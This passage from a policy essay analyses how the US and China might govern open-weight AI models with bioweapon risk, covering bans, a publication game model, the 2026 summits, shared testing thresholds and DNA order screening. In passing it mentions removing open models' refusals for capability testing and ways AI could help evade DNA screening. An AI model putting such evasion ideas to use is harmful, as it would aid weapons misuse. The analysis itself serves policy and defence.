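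| Export control on unpublished weights | Transfers abroad by American developers; publication, if BIS amended the exclusion | Foreign developers and users inside the United States |
| Chip export controls | Some large training runs in China | Developers of small models, and companies that obtain chips elsewhere |
| Orders to hosting sites | Easy downloads and casual use | People with copies, or who use foreign sites |
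| Limits on cloud companies | Private use of the largest models | Users of small models and foreign clouds |
| Conditions on market access | Sales by developers that fail or refuse tests | Developers with no American income, and individual downloaders |
| Purchasing rules | Use by agencies and contractors | Nearly everyone else |

### Who would obey a ban

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, objects to a ban because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy quotes him as saying that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while malicious people abroad would download the model anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly doubts in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

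MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun laws, yet governments have greatly improved public safety by banning guns. Governments also ban child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. Banning models that failed a safety assessment would drive them underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them and other people would have more trouble finding them.

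Abuse material is a closer comparison to open-weight models than guns are, because it also consists of files that people can copy for free. Bans have not eliminated it, but each file removed or offender caught prevents some harm. A ban on a model that could help someone start an epidemic would be harder to make effective, because one successful user could cause most of the damage. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model and a ban stopped 90 of them. If each person would do a similar, small amount of harm, the ban would prevent about nine-tenths of it. If only two of the 100 could make a weapon, and they were also the most persistent, the ban might prevent none.

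MacCarthy's case has a weakness when it comes to biological weapons, because anyone prepared to spend months learning laboratory work would probably spend an afternoon looking for an illegal download. A ban could still help police. If possessing the model were a crime, they could arrest a suspect before they had enough evidence of an attack, and the suspect's search for the file could bring them to police attention.

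Peng's argument about lawful users also depends on what the government bans. A ban on all Chinese open models would impose large costs on companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. MacCarthy proposes banning only models that fail an assessment, so companies could switch to models that pass. Researchers who study dangerous models or develop defences would need an exemption, which a hosting site could manage by checking users' identities.

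Restrictions can also send users to foreign competitors. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, so many users already have alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the June order against Anthropic, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. An essay in Lawfare treats Z.ai's release as the market's response to the order. The timing is weaker evidence than the usage data and shows little about cause, because both developers must have been working on their models well before the order.

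### The two-country problem

If either the United States or China lets a developer publish a dangerous model, people in both countries can download it. A country that restricts its own developers is therefore still exposed to the danger, and it also loses users to the country that allows publication. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how this affects each country's choice.

Suppose each country suffers a harm of 4 if anyone publishes the model. A country that publishes alone gains 3 from wider adoption, and the other loses 2. If both publish, they share the market and gain 1 each. The table gives the total for each country.

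| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −6, China −1 |
| **US publishes** | US −1, China −6 | US −3, China −3 |

Both countries do best if neither publishes. But if the United States expects China to publish, it should publish too, because −3 is better than −6. It will suffer the harm either way, and if it holds back it will lose adoption as well. China faces the same choice.

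The harm does matter if the other country holds back. A country then gets 0 if it also holds back and 3 minus the harm if it releases its model, so it should hold back only if the harm is greater than 3. This gives three situations, depending on how dangerous the model is.

| Harm to each country | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other publishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
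| Less than 1 | Publish | Publish | Both publish, and both gain |
| Between 1 and 3 | Publish | Publish | Both publish, though both would do better by holding back |
| More than 3 | Hold back | Publish | Both hold back if they trust each other; otherwise both publish |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to break an agreement even if it expects the other to keep it, so an agreement would need penalties. The bottom row is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to break the agreement if it is confident that the other will comply. With a harm of 4, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. At that probability, both choices have an expected value of −1.5. Better information about the other side's plans could therefore be enough to produce restraint without penalties.

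These results assume that a second release does no further harm once the first is out. If it added more than 3 to the harm, for example because the second model was much better at biology, a country should hold back even after the other had published. The results also assume that both governments know how large the harm is. The laboratory evidence is too uncertain to establish this, and a government that thinks the harm is 0.5 will see no reason to negotiate with one that thinks it is 4.

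American and Chinese restraint would achieve little if a developer in another country, such as France, published an equivalent model. The two governments also have to control their own developers, which China can do more easily than the United States. They face the choice again with each generation of models, so either could respond to a dangerous release by publishing its own next model. Fear of this might deter both from making such a release, but later restraint would not undo a release that had already happened.

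The assumption that a country must publish everything or nothing is the most doubtful one. If a developer could filter most of the dangerous biology out of a model's training data and keep the model's coding and language skills, nearly as many people would use the model and it would do much less harm. Both countries could then restrict dangerous knowledge without giving up much, and neither would lose many users if the other cheated. *Deep Ignorance* found that this kind of filtering worked on small models. Better evidence that it works on large ones could help the two countries cooperate as much as a treaty would.

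Chinese developers lead in open models, so Chinese restraint matters now. American restraint would matter mainly if an American open model moved clearly ahead.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the May summit, both governments signalled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up further official talks, according to Loke and Casper's article in The Wire China. American media reported that the planned topics included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Neither government confirmed this agenda.

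The September summit produced more definite commitments. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these passages. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not limit the talks to systems more capable than people.

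The published terms do not explain how the incident channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The passages on AI do not mention open weights or biological weapons. Beijing made no immediate comment on the American statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), although Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control.

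Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ in emphasis. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and says Trump told of discussing superintelligence with Xi without going into a specific definition. This is weak evidence of a new commitment, because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and its article does not describe any guardrail. The headline of the Chinese state news agency's report, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is about the general relationship.

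The presidents also differed in public on how much international control of AI they wanted. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

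By early December, the two governments had a forum and an incident channel but no published commitment to test or withhold any model. The channel could help if one government learned that a terrorist group was using a particular model, but by then it would be too late to stop the model's publication.

### A working group and shared thresholds

Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group of specialists from both countries, who would take advice from leading developers and meet regularly to compare concerns and good practice. If that succeeded, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open models and eventually red lines for closed ones too.

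They think open models are a promising subject because anyone can inspect the weights. A laboratory in either country can download the other country's models, remove their refusals and measure their capabilities in biology, without having to trust the other side's report. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models.

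Each side already does some similar work. CAISI tests Chinese open models, while a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper also report that the Cyberspace Administration of China urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A working group could begin by comparing methods on public models, so that neither side would have to reveal an unreleased one.

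Compliance with an agreement is easiest to check once a model's weights are public, when anyone can find out whether the developer broke it. By then no one can withdraw the model, but the other government could still respond before the next release. Checking before publication could prevent more harm, but it requires much more disclosure.

| Commitment | What the other side could verify | What each side would have to disclose |
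|---|---|---|
| Test every public model to a common standard | Yes, by repeating the tests on the weights | Its test methods |
| Test models before publication | Only with access to the unreleased model | The model or a supervised connection to it, and the results |
| Withhold models above a threshold | That no one has published the model, but not who has received it privately | Enough results to show where the model stands |
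| Filter dangerous material from training data | Partly, by testing whether the model knows it | The filtering method, and perhaps samples of the data |
| Report serious incidents | Reports that arrive, but not incidents the other side conceals | Details of the model and the failure |

A supervised connection would let foreign evaluators test an unreleased model through an API without receiving its weights. But the developer might fear distillation, in which the model's outputs are used to train another model, and the evaluators would have to trust that the developer later published the same model they had tested. After release, they could check this by running the same questions on the public weights. The developer could also record the weights file's digital fingerprint with both governments before testing, though this would work only if it published exactly the same file.

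A shared threshold would require the US and China to measure how dangerous a model is without spreading dangerous knowledge. A good test of weapons knowledge contains questions that would be useful to a weapons programme, and a list of those questions shows which steps a government considers most difficult. The two countries could keep their most sensitive questions private and agree only on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

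The two countries could also cooperate to recruit the several hundred participants that a large enough trial of those tasks would need. American and Chinese laboratories could each recruit half and follow the same procedure. The results would still arrive slowly, so the governments would also need a provisional rule for models released during the trial.

Either side could misuse the standards. Loke and Casper warn that the two countries may be tempted to use safety rules to compete with each other. Washington could favour a threshold that excluded Chinese models, and Beijing could call a closed American model unsafe because outsiders cannot inspect it. Rules about particular dangerous abilities would be harder to misuse than rules based on a model's size or nationality, because both sides could apply them to their own models.

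### Biosecurity cooperation

Cooperation could also address the people who misuse models. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith wants the United States to build up its biological intelligence and watch online communities, including the dark web, for signs of people collaborating on harmful models. He would share this work mainly with allies but does not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. He also proposes common standards for commercial and research laboratories, so that a customer could not simply send one of them a dangerous agent to develop.

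Intelligence about a criminal group is easier to share than intelligence about a state. A warning about a named suspect might reveal how an agency found that person, but one about a government laboratory could reveal far more and start a diplomatic dispute. MacCarthy points out that American and Chinese police already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres.

Distrust between the two governments is a particular problem in biology. Goldsmith notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no provisions for verification. Paxton writes in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, because the same tool can help develop medicines or weapons. When Anthropic tried to judge intent, it considered the science itself, whether users hid their identity or location, and whether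 they worked at a credible institution. Governments could exchange indicators of this kind without giving each other access to their laboratories, though they would still disagree about some cases.

### Screening DNA orders

Checking orders for synthetic DNA can stop some attempts to make biological weapons, whichever AI model the attacker used. Before making the DNA, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory might get its DNA after sending more documents, while an unknown buyer with a home address would not.

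Unlike limits on weights, screening remains useful after a dangerous model is public. It also works against people who rely on textbooks, and it doesn't slow AI research. Its main weakness is that a rejected customer can try another supplier. Suppose nine in ten suppliers screen their orders and each catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier has an 85.5 per cent chance of being stopped. If the customer makes five independent attempts with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54 per cent. If every supplier screened, that chance would fall to about 23 per cent, and it would fall further if suppliers shared their rejections, as America's AI Action Plan recommends.

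The American approach relies on conditions attached to federal research money, so a private buyer with no grant can order from a supplier that doesn't screen. A law that applied to every supplier would close that gap within the United States. It wouldn't cover foreign suppliers, so screening suits an agreement with China. Each government's investigators could test compliance by ordering harmless sequences that both sides had agreed to treat as dangerous. Neither government would have to open a laboratory to inspectors or reveal an AI model.

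AI could make it harder to screen DNA orders. A design tool might produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has a sequence different enough to escape a simple comparison. A language model might help a user divide an order between suppliers. Suppliers can respond by predicting what a sequence does and by comparing their orders with those of other suppliers. They can also update their software as new methods appear, which developers cannot do with model weights that people have already downloaded. Small machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory are harder to supervise, so their manufacturers would have to build in similar checks.

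Screening gene orders does not stop someone who collects a pathogen from nature or steals a sample, and it does not address chemical weapons. The nearest chemical equivalent is controls on precursors, the ingredients of toxic agents. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. Like screening, these controls work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. But many precursors have ordinary industrial uses and are sold in large quantities, so a small diversion is easier to hide than an order for a pathogen's genes.
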